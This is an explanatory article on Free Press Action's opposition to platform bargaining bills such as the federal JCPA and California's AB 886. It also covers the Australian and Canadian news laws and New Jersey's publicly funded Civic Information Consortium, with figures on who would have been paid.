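# Free Press on paying for journalism: the bargaining bills, public grants and California's deal with Google

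## What is Free Press, and why did it oppose the federal bill to make platforms pay for news?

Free Press is a US advocacy group, founded in 2003, that campaigns on media policy, including media ownership, open access to the internet, hate and disinformation on social platforms, and public money for local news. Most of the group's positions on paying for journalism appeared under the name of its lobbying arm, Free Press Action. Neither is connected to The Free Press, a news site.

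The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) was a bill in Congress to let news publishers and broadcasters bargain jointly with the largest online platforms, chiefly Google and Facebook's owner Meta, over payment for news. Free Press Action opposed it from 2021 onward. It agreed with the sponsors that local journalism was in trouble and that the platforms had too much power, but it objected to who would get the money and on what terms. It wanted a tax on online advertising to pay for noncommercial reporting instead.

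### The decline of local news

The Falls Church News-Press (2023) reported that more than 2,500 US newspapers had closed by 2023. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Free Press Action's submission to a House hearing, González, Aaron and Turner (2021) estimated that the US news industry lost about 8,200 newsroom jobs during 2020, including some 3,400 reporting jobs. That was roughly a tenth of each category, while total US employment fell 6.2 percent. Newspapers accounted for about 60 percent of the losses. Because of the pandemic, these figures are a poor guide to the pace of job losses in other years.

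Print advertising used to pay for most of this reporting, and the platforms now dominate the online market that displaced it. The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade association, says the dominant platforms take most US digital advertising revenue. Free Press Action did not dispute their dominance, but said that print advertising revenue, adjusted for inflation, had fallen every year since 2000, beginning before Google and Facebook grew large. It said a local paper had once been one of the few ways for advertisers to reach a whole town every day, and the internet gave them many others. The dates show that the platforms did not start the decline, but not how much they worsened it.

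Ownership matters too, because money paid to a newspaper goes to its owner. Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy clients, have bought newspaper chains. Free Press Action's usual example was Alden Global Capital, which it accused of buying local papers, laying off staff and cutting news budgets.

### Australia and Canada

Two other countries had already tried, or were about to try, what Congress was considering. Australia adopted a bargaining code in 2021, a law to make large platforms negotiate payments to publishers. Meta could avoid paying by carrying no news, as Stan (2026) recounts in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. In August 2026 the Australian parliament closed this gap with a levy of 2.5 percent on local advertising revenue. The levy applies to Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn whether or not they carry news.

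Platforms can reduce the levy by signing deals with at least eight publishers. According to SBS News' *Australia's new media bargaining laws put pressure on tech platforms to pay* (2026), spending with large publishers counts at 150 percent of its value and spending with smaller ones at 200 percent, and no single deal can cover more than a quarter of the levy. A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe A$25 million, which it could cancel with A$12.5 million of deals with small and medium-sized outlets or about A$16.7 million with large ones. The government had planned to cap any one outlet's share of a platform's levy payment at 17 percent, but it went back to 25 percent after Nine and News Corp objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

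Canada passed its Online News Act in 2023, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there. The block was still in place in November 2026, according to Murray (2026) in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains*. *Is the JCPA Coming Back?*, from Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that fought the US bill, says that publishers' online traffic, engagement and revenue had plummeted about a year into the block.

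The Canadian law may not last. Meta now calls the return of news "very likely", according to MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026). The culture minister, Marc Miller, has conceded that the Act and a companion law on streaming have not worked as quickly as the government hoped. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) says reports of a deal with Meta may be true, but Miller will not discuss the talks. Meanwhile, the government is funding culture and news itself. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, counts roughly C$1.5 billion of new or renewed support in the 2026 budget, including about half a billion in tax credits for employing journalists.

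### How the bill would have worked

The U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023* (2023) set out which news outlets could bargain with platforms. A publication qualified if it served a mainly US audience, employed professionals to do original reporting, updated at least weekly, had a process for correcting errors and had no more than 1,500 full-time employees. It also needed either $100,000 a year in editorial revenue, a registered serial number for an affiliated periodical, or a nonprofit owner. Broadcasters needed a federal license and a similar news operation, but had no staff limit. Television networks could not join, but stations they owned could.

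Under the bill, news outlets would have bargained with platforms that had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. A platform also needed either a billion users worldwide or an owner with US sales or a market value above $550 billion.

Under the bill, a news outlet would have started bargaining by publishing a notice inviting others to join it. Two or more outlets could form a "joint negotiation entity", in which each member had one vote. Competitors who agree on a price ordinarily break antitrust law, but a six-year exemption would have let members negotiate together and jointly withhold their content from the platform. Each side would have had to support its offer with data, including an estimate of the revenue the news added to the platform's business. The platform could not subtract the value of referrals, the visits its links send to news sites.

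If talks failed after 180 days, a group made up only of publishers could demand final-offer arbitration. Each side would submit one proposal to a panel of three arbitrators, and the panel would have to choose one of the two without changing it. This method discourages extreme demands because the panel is likely to reject them. The decision would bind both sides for at least five years. Groups that included broadcasters could not demand arbitration.

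The bill barred agreements on content moderation, meaning how a platform ranks, labels or suppresses anyone's content, and its antitrust exemption did not cover discussions of that subject. Platforms could not discriminate against an outlet in connection with the bargaining because of its size or views. They also could not retaliate against an outlet for taking part, for instance by removing it from search results or ranking it lower. Outlets could sue over either violation.

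### From 2021 to 2026

The bill's sponsors introduced it in March 2021, the third attempt since 2018 (AppleMagazine, *Bill to Aid US Publishers vs. Google, Facebook Rises Again*). In September 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a heavily revised version by 15 votes to 7 (Radio Online, *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act Introduced*). That December, reports emerged that lawmakers might attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Google and Meta pushed back, and Congress cut the measure (Engadget, *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act*).

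Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, reintroduced the bill on March 30, 2023. The committee approved it again on June 15, and it went onto the Senate's calendar on July 18, according to ProPublica's *S.1094*. That page lists 18 cosponsors, nine from each side of the chamber. The bill got no further, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists it as dead from January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended.

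The JCPA appears to have had no successor. In November 2026 the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' lobby, announced its support for a different measure, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, in *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Senator Roger Wicker, one of the act's two sponsors, had also cosponsored the JCPA.

### Free Press Action's case

The March 2021 statement already contained most of Free Press's argument. In it, González and two colleagues told the House antitrust subcommittee that newspapers and broadcasters were in different financial positions and should not get the same remedy. Adjusted for inflation, newspaper revenue had fallen 39 percent since 2010, while broadcast television revenue had risen 63 percent, partly because of the fees that cable companies pay to carry local stations. Nexstar, the largest television broadcaster,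 increased its net profit by 88 percent in 2020, partly by cutting costs. They advised against joint bargaining altogether and asked that any law allowing it at least exclude television.

They also set terms for any public help. Recipients should spend the money on local reporting, and the law should forbid them to use it for share buybacks, debt payments or dividends. To raise the money, they proposed a tax on targeted online advertising. They estimated that a 2 percent tax on the ten largest platforms' US advertising revenue in 2020 would have raised more than $2 billion. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting or a new endowment could have distributed this to noncommercial journalism.

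When the revised bill reached the Senate committee, Free Press Action concentrated on its size limit. Mike Rispoli, its senior director of journalism policy, called the bill's focus on small outlets "nothing but a head-fake" in Free Press' *The JCPA Is the Wrong Solution to the Crisis in Journalism* (2022). The 2023 text supports his main point, because the limit of 1,500 employees applies to each publication and not to its parent company. A hedge fund that owned dozens of papers could have entered all of them in the bargaining. Public Knowledge found that the limit excluded only three newspaper publishers in the country. Sinclair, a television group with about 13,000 employees, faced no limit. Each license holder could join a bargaining group with its own vote, so a broadcaster with many stations could have outvoted the group's independent outlets.

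The claim that money would simply follow size goes further than the 2023 bill supports. Under the bill, 65 percent of an arbitration award was to be divided according to each publisher's spending on journalists as a share of its whole budget. If one paper spent $3 million of a $10 million budget on journalists, or 30 percent, and another spent $300,000 of $500,000, or 60 percent, the smaller paper would, on a literal reading, have twice the weight of the larger one. If the two shared a $1 million award, the smaller paper would get about $433,000 of the $650,000 divided under this rule. That would be a startling result, and the bill does not explain how to turn the shares into dollars.

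Free Press Action had a stronger case when it complained that nothing would make the money reach reporters. The 65 percent rule divided an award among outlets but did not restrict how owners spent their share. Recipients only had to file an annual account with the Federal Trade Commission, including a good-faith estimate of how much went to journalists. An owner could have used all of the money to pay down debt, as long as the account disclosed it. Public Knowledge mentions later discussions about requiring 70 percent of the proceeds to go to newsrooms, which would have met much of this objection.

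In *Congress Could Sneak a Bad Journalism Bill into Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2022), Free Press objected that a last-minute change shut out nonprofit publications such as Outlier Media in Detroit. That objection no longer applied to the 2023 bill, which expressly included publications with nonprofit owners.

Sinclair remained the group's main example. A 2023 campaign email from Free Press Action named it among the bill's biggest beneficiaries and accused it of closing local newsrooms and replacing their work with national, right-wing programming. The bill covered broadcasters like Sinclair on weaker terms than newspapers, because they could not force a platform into arbitration. They could still sue a platform that refused to bargain in good faith, and a court could award damages close to the value of their last reasonable offer.

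Free Press Action warned in 2022 that the bill's ban on viewpoint discrimination "essentially outlaws" a platform's freedom to remove hate speech or curate what it shows. The 2023 text is narrower than that. It forbade discrimination in connection with the bargaining and retaliation for taking part in it, but otherwise let a platform apply its own rules. Still, an outlet that lost its ranking after joining a negotiation could allege retaliation and sue, and the platform would have to prove its motives in court. Some platforms might well have left objectionable material up to avoid such lawsuits. Free Press also quoted Senator Kennedy as saying that the bill would bar the companies from filtering or suppressing content, which gave critics further reason to worry.

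The last objection concerned links. In 2021 the group had already rejected Australia's code and various "link taxes", the opponents' term for a duty to pay when linking to or displaying news, as a threat to the open internet. Anyone can link to a page without asking or paying, and search engines depend on that. The JCPA put a price on "access", which it defined as acquiring, crawling or indexing content, and it also covered platforms that merely direct users to news. The bill included a clause stating that it did not change copyright law, but Public Knowledge feared that courts could still read it as giving publishers a new right over links. Free Press Action found the ban on counting referrals especially hard to defend. A newspaper can show advertisements or sell subscriptions to the readers a search engine sends it, and a price that ignores referrals leaves out that benefit.

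### The supporters' answer

Supporters of the bill argued that a local paper has too little power to bargain with Google alone. If it withdraws from Google, it loses readers while Google is barely affected, so it has to take what it can get. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Saving the News from Big Tech* presents joint bargaining as a way to correct this imbalance. Jennifer Bertetto, chief executive of the newspaper company Trib Total Media, testified to the Senate that Google paid the company $144,000 a year, while Trib's journalists cost $7 million, according to Competition Policy International's *Klobuchar & Kennedy Re-Introduce Journalism Antitrust Bill*.

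So Google's payment covered about 2 percent of the cost of the reporting, and the paper could count on Google for little of its payroll. Under the bill, though, what Google owed would have depended on how much revenue the Trib's work added to Google's business, not on what the reporting cost. The News/Media Alliance's *Big Tech is Threatening Quality Journalism* (2025) claims that Google and Meta take most of the revenue that should go to publishers, but that assumes publishers earned it, which is the question at issue.

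The bargaining argument is a good reply to the charge that the bill would create a cartel, at least where the members are small papers that no platform needs individually. It is weaker for large broadcasters, and it does not address what owners would do with the money. The limit on publisher size excluded too few companies to be strong evidence that the bill was for small outlets, though supporters offered it as proof.

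### Who else opposed it

Free Press Action opposed the bill alongside other advocacy groups and a technology industry lobby. It signed a letter to the Senate committee with Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital civil-liberties group) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (a lobby for technology companies), according to R Street Institute's *Advocates, Industry Urge Senate Judiciary to Halt Journalism Bill*. Public Knowledge says organizations representing small online newsrooms and the Black press also traditionally opposed the bill, so opposition extended beyond the platforms' allies.

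The groups opposing the bill did not all want the same thing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) objected to compulsory arbitration and to singling out a few companies by their market value and number of users. Free Press Action, by contrast, was willing to single out the largest platforms and wanted Congress to tax their advertising.

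## Who would have been paid under California's journalism bill?

The California Journalism Preservation Act (CJPA, AB 886) shared the aim of the federal JCPA, but California could not let publishers bargain as a group because a state cannot suspend federal antitrust law. Instead, the bill would have required the largest platforms to pay every news outlet that qualified. Free Press Action's study of the first version suggested that television companies and national publishers would get most of the money. In June 2024, amendments replaced the formula Free Press Action had criticized with one based on the number of journalists an outlet employed to cover California, though large owners could still receive payments.

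### The usage fee

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, announced the bill in March 2023 with support from the California News Publishers Association and the News/Media Alliance. According to her office's *Assemblymember Wicks authors bill to make Big Tech pay usage fees* (2023), platforms would owe a "journalism usage fee" when they used local news and sold advertising alongside it. Wicks argued that news outlets, not platforms, bore the whole cost of reporting.

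Under the spring 2023 text of the California Legislature's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2023), a platform would set aside a percentage of each month's revenue from advertising shown to Californians and divide it among eligible news outlets by "allocation share". An outlet's share was the number of pages the platform showed Californians that linked to or displayed the outlet's work, divided by the number that linked to or displayed any eligible outlet's work. If a platform earned $500 million from this advertising in a month and the percentage was 2, the pool would be $10 million, and an outlet with a 5 percent share would get $500,000.

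The March text left the percentage blank. Amendments in April called for setting it through final-offer arbitration, which, like the JCPA's, did not account for the value of referrals.

The bill's eligibility tests for broadcasters and publications largely followed the JCPA's. At least a quarter of a publication's content had to concern current matters of public interest. Unlike the JCPA, the bill didn't limit the size of eligible outlets, so Fox News and The New York Times could be paid as well as a neighborhood website.

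Recipients would have had to spend at least 70 percent of the money on journalists and on "maintaining or enhancing the production and distribution of news". That wording would have covered many expenses besides reporters' wages.

The Assembly passed the bill 55 to 6 in June 2023. In July, Wicks and Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, postponed it until 2024 and scheduled a hearing to be held first. Umberg said in *Bill to be heard in Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2023) that the main concern was ensuring that the benefits went to local journalists.

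### What Free Press Action measured

That November, Free Press Action published its study, *Crumbs for California* (Turner and Frandsen, 2023), which estimated how the fees would be divided among outlets. Turner and Frandsen knew of no service that counted the pages on which Google or Facebook displayed each outlet's links, so they used July 2023 referral figures from the analytics firm Similarweb. They assumed that if one outlet had ten times another's referrals, the platforms probably displayed its links about ten times as often.

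The local sample had 58 websites in seven California markets, from 26 television stations, 10 daily newspapers, and 22 independent, nonprofit or ethnic outlets. The national sample had 100 websites. Turner and Frandsen included additional partisan, sports and entertainment sites to show what such outlets stood to gain. Similarweb's data covered the whole country, so they counted 90 percent of each local site's traffic as Californian. They counted 9.68 percent for national sites, which was the seven markets' share of the US population.

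The Meta figures show how a fixed sum would be divided. Suppose that arbitrators had ordered Meta to pay an illustrative $10 million and that these 158 websites were the only claimants. The referral numbers below come from the study, except for the newspapers' total, which is calculated from the study's statement that national sites had seven times as many referrals.

| Class of outlet | Websites | Meta referrals, July 2023 | Payment to the class | Average per website |
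|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sites | 100 | 9.2 million | $5.8 million | $58,000 |
| Local television stations | 26 | 5.1 million | $3.2 million | $123,000 |
| Daily newspapers | 10 | 1.3 million | $0.8 million | $81,000 |
| Independent, nonprofit and ethnic outlets | 22 | 0.36 million | $0.2 million | $10,000 |

The average television station would get about 12 times as much as the average small outlet. The small outlets together would get about 2 percent of Meta's money. They received about 1 percent of referrals from Alphabet's platforms, Google and YouTube. National sites received 3.5 times as many Alphabet referrals as all the local sites combined, and ESPN alone received nearly 100 times as many as the average small outlet.

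Turner and Frandsen also grouped the websites by owner and found that seven companies received more than half of the referrals from each platform. The Murdoch family's companies, which include Fox News and the New York Post, received more than 14 percent of the sample's California referrals from Meta and more than 10 percent of those from Alphabet. The 25 right-leaning sites averaged about 56,000 Meta referrals each, compared with 16,000 for the small local outlets. For Alphabet, the study's main text gives averages of 635,000 for the right-leaning sites and 104,000 for the small local outlets, which is about six times as many, although its summary gives the difference as four times.

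Local markets showed the same pattern. In Bakersfield, three television stations received 90 percent of the Meta traffic to local outlets. In Fresno, the independent site Fresnoland had too few Meta referrals for Similarweb to measure.

The study found that broadcasters and national outlets would have gained the most from the bill, though the campaign against it drew attention to hedge funds. Daily newspapers would have received a much smaller share, and Turner and Frandsen expected hedge funds to take most of that. This is less certain for Google's money, because the seven largest owners the study listed for it included the investment company of Patrick Soon-Shiong, the billionaire owner of the Los Angeles Times.

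### How far the numbers can be trusted

Turner and Frandsen acknowledged that they could not forecast actual payments. Nobody knew what value arbitrators would put on news, and referrals measure clicks rather than pages displayed, which is what the bill counted. Similarweb's figures for very small sites were also unreliable. For example, they showed nearly a quarter of the traffic to El Popular, a Spanish-language paper in Bakersfield, coming from Norway.

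Free Press called the small outlets' 2 percent an upper limit because hundreds of other websites would also claim a share. That is true for the 22 outlets it sampled, but not strictly for small outlets as a class, because the sample left out many other small outlets. Those outlets probably had little traffic to add.

The choice of national sites matters more. To be paid, ESPN and People would have had to pass the 25 percent test and also perform a public information function comparable to a newspaper's. Arbitrators might have disagreed with Free Press Action about whether they did. The Murdoch percentages are also shares of a hand-picked sample, but Free Press' *Big Media Would Get a Windfall from a California Journalism Bill* described them as shares of all of Meta's and Alphabet's California referrals, which the study had not measured.

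In one place the study probably understated what newspapers would get. Turner and Frandsen thought newspapers were unlikely to get meaningful payments from Google because nearly half of the unpaid search traffic to the Los Angeles Times came from people who had typed some version of its name. But the bill made no exception for such searches, and elsewhere they said that a results page for "NBC News" would count toward a payment to its owner, Comcast.

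Even so, a small outlet's share under the first formula could have been several times the study's estimate and still have been small.

### Clickbait, and why excluding big companies would not help

Free Press Action also expected the formula to change what publishers produced. The pool was fixed in any period, so an outlet could gain only at the expense of others, and each displayed page raised its outlet's share regardless of the page's quality. Turner and Frandsen predicted that companies with money to spend would produce cheap viral stories and tune their pages for search engines. The extra clicks would push those pages higher in the platforms' rankings. Small outlets would lose part of their payment and, worse, some of their readers. Mike Rispoli of Free Press made the same case in *Lawmakers must ensure that preserving California journalism doesn’t enable clickbait*, published by CalMatters.

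This was a prediction that could not be tested with the traffic data. Publishers already earn advertising money from clicks, so the effect would have depended on how much the fee added. Turner and Frandsen also argued that arbitrators might value news at very little. If so, small outlets would indeed have received very little, but publishers would also have had little reason to join what the study called a "clickbait gold rush".

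Turner and Frandsen argued that excluding the biggest companies might be unconstitutional and would not raise anyone else's payment. In the example above, removing the national sites would raise the small outlets' share of the remaining referrals from 2.3 to 5.3 percent. But the arbitrators were supposed to base the pool on the value that news brought to the platform, so without the national sites' contribution it would shrink from $10 million to about $4.2 million. The small outlets would get about $225,000 either way.

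The argument works only if the pool depends on the value of the outlets' content. If lawmakers set the pool at a flat $10 million and excluded the national sites, the small outlets would get about $530,000. Turner and Frandsen therefore went too far in saying that no amendment could fix the bill, since the legislature could replace the formula, as it began to do in June 2024.

### Paying by headcount

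The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that month, describes the new version. Platforms could either pay a flat annual sum, which the bill left blank, or go to arbitration. Either way, the money would go to outlets in proportion to the number of journalists they employed mainly to produce content for Californians.

An outlet with five or fewer employees could count every $40,000 it paid to freelancers as one journalist, up to four. At least 1 percent of the money was set aside for outlets that would otherwise receive less than $25,000. The 70 percent rule, lowered to 50 percent for the smallest outlets, now covered both journalists and support staff. Support staff included advertising sales, personnel and security, but not executives.

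Under this formula a viral story earned nothing extra, so the clickbait argument no longer applied. Fox News could count only journalists who worked mainly for a California audience, so the Murdoch percentages were of little use in predicting who would be paid. The change would also have affected the Salinas Californian, a paper in the Gannett chain with no full-time reporters. LION Publishers' *Which publishers will benefit, and which wouldn’t*, a letter from an association of small online news sites, warned that under the first version of the bill the paper could be paid for republishing stories from Gannett's other papers. Under the amended bill it would have had no journalists to count.

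Large owners still had advantages. A newsroom of 100 would receive 20 times as much as a newsroom of five, with no upper limit, and profitable television stations remained eligible. Hedge funds could also collect for the journalists they still employed. How much each group would have received is unclear, because Free Press Action did not repeat its study with employment figures.

*Asm. Buffy Wicks' Amended AB886*, by Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for public support of local journalism, called the new version "vastly improved" because it paid by headcount, but also listed remaining problems. Rebuild Local News and Free Press Action then wrote an explainer together, *The California Legislature's Local News Push* (Free Press, 2024). It predicted that platforms would choose the flat payment and noted that the bill still had no size cap. The explainer linked to a comparison, *What's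 in the new CJPA?*, which said the bill was no longer a pure link tax but could still be called a "linking tax" because platforms had to pay for access to outlets' sites. In June, the Senate committee still listed Free Press Action as an opponent.

### The unions' and publishers' case

The Media Guild of the West, the union for journalists at the Los Angeles Times and the hedge-fund-owned Southern California News Group, voted unanimously to back the bill in 2023. Its condition was that any such law serve the public interest and protect or create journalism jobs, according to *Media Guild of the West declares support for California Journalism Preservation Act*, from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks.

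The unions thought the 70 percent rule met that condition. NewsGuild (2024) and ten other labor organizations told the Senate committee in a letter that unions at papers owned by hedge funds and private equity especially supported it. Outlets would have to tell staff how they planned to spend the money. They would also have to publish a report each year, and a platform could withhold payment if they did not. These terms were much stricter than the JCPA's.

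The payments would not necessarily have created jobs. The Senate committee's analysis records the concern that a hedge fund could use the money for wages it was already paying. Suppose a newspaper with a $5 million payroll receives $1 million from the platforms and must spend $700,000 of it on staff. The owner can put that $700,000 toward existing wages and withdraw the same amount of its own money, leaving the payroll at $5 million. Including the unrestricted $300,000, the owner is $1 million better off without hiring anyone. The annual report would show that the number of staff had not grown, but the bill did not require growth.

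The headcount formula was the better protection, because an owner who cut a tenth of their journalists would lose roughly a tenth of the next payment.

In *Big Tech is behind those creepy "oppose AB 886" ads in California*, the guild's president, Matt Pearce, objected to the focus on hedge funds. No hedge fund had forced layoffs at the public broadcasters KQED and LAist, and Soon-Shiong had cut 40 percent of the Los Angeles Times's news staff since 2019 while losing tens of millions of dollars. Pearce argued that the cuts would continue even if every hedge fund left California, so lawmakers should make journalists cheaper to employ everywhere. This is a good argument for helping the whole industry, but it does not explain why a profitable television group should get the same subsidy per journalist as a struggling website.

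In CalMatters' *Journalism preservation bill gives California newsrooms much-needed leverage over Big Tech*, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, defended payments to large outlets, arguing that they employ thousands of people and pay for expensive investigations. Radsch's main argument was that outlets had been accepting whatever Google and Meta offered, and that the bill would force the companies to negotiate, including over the use of news to train AI models. Radsch cited an estimate that the two companies owed US publishers at least $13 billion a year.

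Google told the Senate committee that under 2 percent of its searches worldwide in 2022 were for news and that it showed no ads on most searches. Free Press Action's study was about how the pool of money would be divided, not this dispute over its size.

The leverage would also have disappeared if the platforms stopped carrying news. Meta threatened to do this in California, as it had done in Canada, and in April 2024 Google tested removing links to California news sites. The bill prohibited retaliation against an outlet for claiming payment, but a company that dropped all news might have argued that it wasn't retaliating against any outlet.

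### The technology lobby's hedge-fund argument

The companies that would have had to pay also criticized hedge funds in their campaign against the bill. Pearce quotes an advertisement from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. It warned that local news was "under siege from big, out-of-state media companies and hedge funds" and urged Californians to oppose the bill, saying it would subsidize national and global media corporations. By then the amended bill counted only journalists working mainly for a California audience, so the charge about national companies was out of date.

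Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby that Google helps to fund, named Alden Global Capital as a beneficiary. Its *SAY NO TO CJPA* complained that owners could keep up to 30 percent of the money and quoted Free Press Action's analysis in support. Jarvis (2024), a paper on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, also named hedge-fund owners among the main beneficiaries. After the amendments, SIIA, a software industry association, predicted in *AB 886 Amendment Concerns* (2024) that hedge funds would still receive much of the money because they owned so many local papers.

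Pearce answered that Google was a major funder or member of most of the loudest outside groups opposing the bill. LION Publishers disclosed in its letter that Google and Meta paid for much of its work. These ties are a reason to check the groups' claims, but they don't make the claims wrong. LION's members had good reason to worry about the first version of the bill, since their median revenue in 2022 was $130,000 and many fell below the bill's $100,000 revenue threshold.

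The bill cleared the Senate's Judiciary and Appropriations committees in 2024 but never became law, because the state made a deal with Google instead.

### Oregon's version

Free Press Action made a fuller case against paying by headcount in April 2025, when Oregon's Senate was considering SB 686, the Oregon Journalism Protection Act. The bill would have divided 90 percent of the platforms' money among newsrooms according to the number of journalists they employed. The other 10 percent would have gone to a new public body, partly modeled on New Jersey's Civic Information Consortium, that would make grants for local news.

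In written testimony for Free Press Action (2025), Rispoli asked senators to reject the bill as it stood because its broad eligibility and headcount formula would together favor companies with the biggest newsrooms, such as the broadcasters Sinclair and Nexstar and the newspaper chains Gannett and Lee. National companies already ran nearly half of Oregon's remaining newspapers. Rispoli also warned that platforms might block news, which would hurt small outlets most, and that the arbitration system was vulnerable to a court challenge.

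The testimony named the likely beneficiaries but gave no staff numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the California study. It also conceded that Oregon Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit, could be one of the largest recipients.

If Oregon kept the headcount formula, Rispoli wanted higher rates for small outlets and a cap on what any one outlet could receive. Free Press Action preferred that the state raise the money with a tax on advertising, which legal researchers at UCLA had rated the cleanest option, and distribute it mainly through the grantmaking body.

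## What public funding does Free Press want instead?

Free Press wants governments to tax online advertising and give the money to independent bodies that make grants for local news. Its model for such a body is New Jersey's Civic Information Consortium, which Free Press Action campaigned to create. But the consortium has no dedicated tax and depends on what the state gives it each year. In September 2026, California instead chose a tax credit for each journalist an outlet employs.

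### Paying where news is missing

Free Press bases its position on the idea that local news is a public good. *AB 2222* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Revenue and Taxation's analysis of California's tax-credit bill, explains the economics. Once an outlet publishes a story, anyone can repeat it, so the outlet can't charge everyone who benefits. A town of 5,000 may need a reporter at its council meetings as much as a city does, but it has far fewer readers and advertisers to pay for one.

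Free Press' *California's Closed-Door Deal & the Fight for Local Journalism* (2024) called the decline of local news "a community crisis, not just an industry crisis". Free Press wanted lawmakers to ask residents what information they lacked before deciding whom to fund, especially in rural and low-income areas, communities of color and places where many people don't speak English. A town with no news outlet would have received nothing under either version of AB 886, because one based payments on outlets' traffic and the other on their headcount.

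### A trust fund in place of a link fee

As an alternative to AB 886, Free Press proposed in 2023 that California start a public-media trust fund with a tax on advertising revenue. After building up its capital, the fund would pay for journalism without further support from the state or business.

The large platforms would still have provided most of the initial money. But a platform would owe the tax even if it dropped all news, whereas dropping news might have let it escape the fee in AB 886. The tax also would not charge for links, and the state could divide the money without counting clicks.

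Free Press's outline gave no tax rate or target size. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its capital a year, it would need $500 million to make $20 million in annual grants. Lawmakers would have to leave the capital alone while it grew. New Jersey had a large sum available in 2017 and spent nearly all of it on other things.

### How New Jersey created its consortium

The New Jersey campaign began in February 2016 with a meeting at Montclair State University, which Timothy Karr of Free Press describes in Pressing Issues' *Looking Back, Looking Forward on New Jersey's Groundbreaking Effort*. The state was losing newspapers quickly, and many of its larger outlets served audiences in New York or Philadelphia. The federal government was preparing an auction in which television stations could give up frequencies for wireless companies to use. New Jersey's public stations had spare frequencies, and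 the campaigners hoped to get about $20 million of the proceeds for local news.

A lobbyist told Karr that the plan didn't have "a snowball's chance in hell". Free Press Action and its allies held ten listening sessions around the state, built a coalition and encouraged thousands of residents to contact their legislators.

The auction brought in about $332 million. A 2017 bill, *An Act establishing the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium*, would have given the consortium $20 million a year for five years from the proceeds. Governor Chris Christie's budget instead used nearly $322 million to fill a gap, according to the *Governor's Statement Upon Signing Assembly Bill No. 3628* (2018), issued by his successor, Phil Murphy.

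The sponsors then asked for $20 million from the general budget, but lawmakers removed that in June 2018 and substituted up to $5 million from a public broadcasting trust fund. The state treasurer said the fund held far less than that, so the consortium could expect almost no money when Murphy signed the law on August 24, 2018. A bill to give it $5 million died in committee, according to LegiScan's *NJ S2987* (2018).

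### Who chooses the grants

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act establishing the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium* (2018) set up the consortium as a nonprofit corporation of five public universities. Kean University later became the sixth. The board originally had 15 members and now has 16, according to the NJ State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2024).

The governor appoints two members, who can't belong to the same party. The president of the Senate, the speaker of the General Assembly and the two minority leaders each appoint one. Each university president names someone with experience in journalism, media or technology, and these 12 members elect the other four. Limits on party membership also apply to the universities' appointees and the elected members. If each legislative leader picks someone from their own party, neither party can hold more than nine seats.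 The 2017 bill gave the minority leaders no appointments.

A grant application must show a partnership between a member university and a local community, media or technology organization. The person representing the university originally had to be a faculty member or graduate student, but since 2024 an administrator can also fill that role. If a university handles the grant money as the applicant's fiscal sponsor, the universities must add 10 percent in cash or services, which is $6,000 on a $60,000 grant.

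The law also gives the board six goals to fund, including better civic information, journalism training, service to low-income, racial and ethnic communities that the media have neglected, and helping outlets survive without government support. The board approves the grants and works with staff to set the measures for judging each project.

Every grant agreement must state that the recipient is independent of the state, the universities and its other funders. Funders must acknowledge in writing that their money doesn't entitle them to influence content. Each year, the consortium must hold three public hearings and publish a list of all applicants and grant recipients, so outsiders can see whom it turned down.

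### The money, year by year

Free Press noted at the time that the first state money arrived more than two years after the law. The later figures come mainly from the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium (*NJ Civic Information Consortium secures $4M in funding*, 2023; 2024) and Free Press (*New Jersey Legislature and Governor Murphy Dedicate $2.5 Million*, 2025; *New Jersey Lawmakers Restore Funding for the Civic Information Consortium*, 2026). New Jersey's fiscal 2027 began in July 2026.

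| Fiscal year | State money | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $500,000 | First state appropriation |
| 2022 | About $1 million | Inferred from Free Press, which said the 2023 proposal doubled funding |
| 2023 | $2 million | Governor's proposal; the final sum may differ |
| 2024 | $4 million | |
| 2025 | $3 million | Governor had proposed $2 million |
| 2026 | $2.5 million | Governor had proposed nothing |
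| 2027 | $1 million | Governor had proposed nothing |

These sums add up to about $14 million over seven years, compared with $100 million over five years in the 2017 bill. Pressing Issues quotes a think tank's estimate that $2.5 million comes to about $1.25 per resident, but the state has roughly 9.5 million people, so it is about 26 cents each.

Murphy and the next governor, Mikie Sherrill, both Democrats, each proposed cutting the consortium's funding to zero. In *Major Win*, Free Press blamed the first proposal on unrelated budget constraints. Both times advocates persuaded the legislature to put money back, but in 2026 they got less than half of the $2.5 million they wanted.

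The consortium's board postponed its June 2026 grant vote until the budget was final. In July it gave $630,000 to 13 existing grantees for six months instead of the usual 12 and made no new grants, according to the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium (2026). These grants averaged about $48,000, compared with about $91,000 for 12 renewals a year earlier, so the monthly rate hardly changed, but newsrooms could plan only half as far ahead. Nine more renewals in September, worth $376,000, brought total grants since 2021 to about $13.8 million, according to the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium's *News & Resources*. That total includes private donations.

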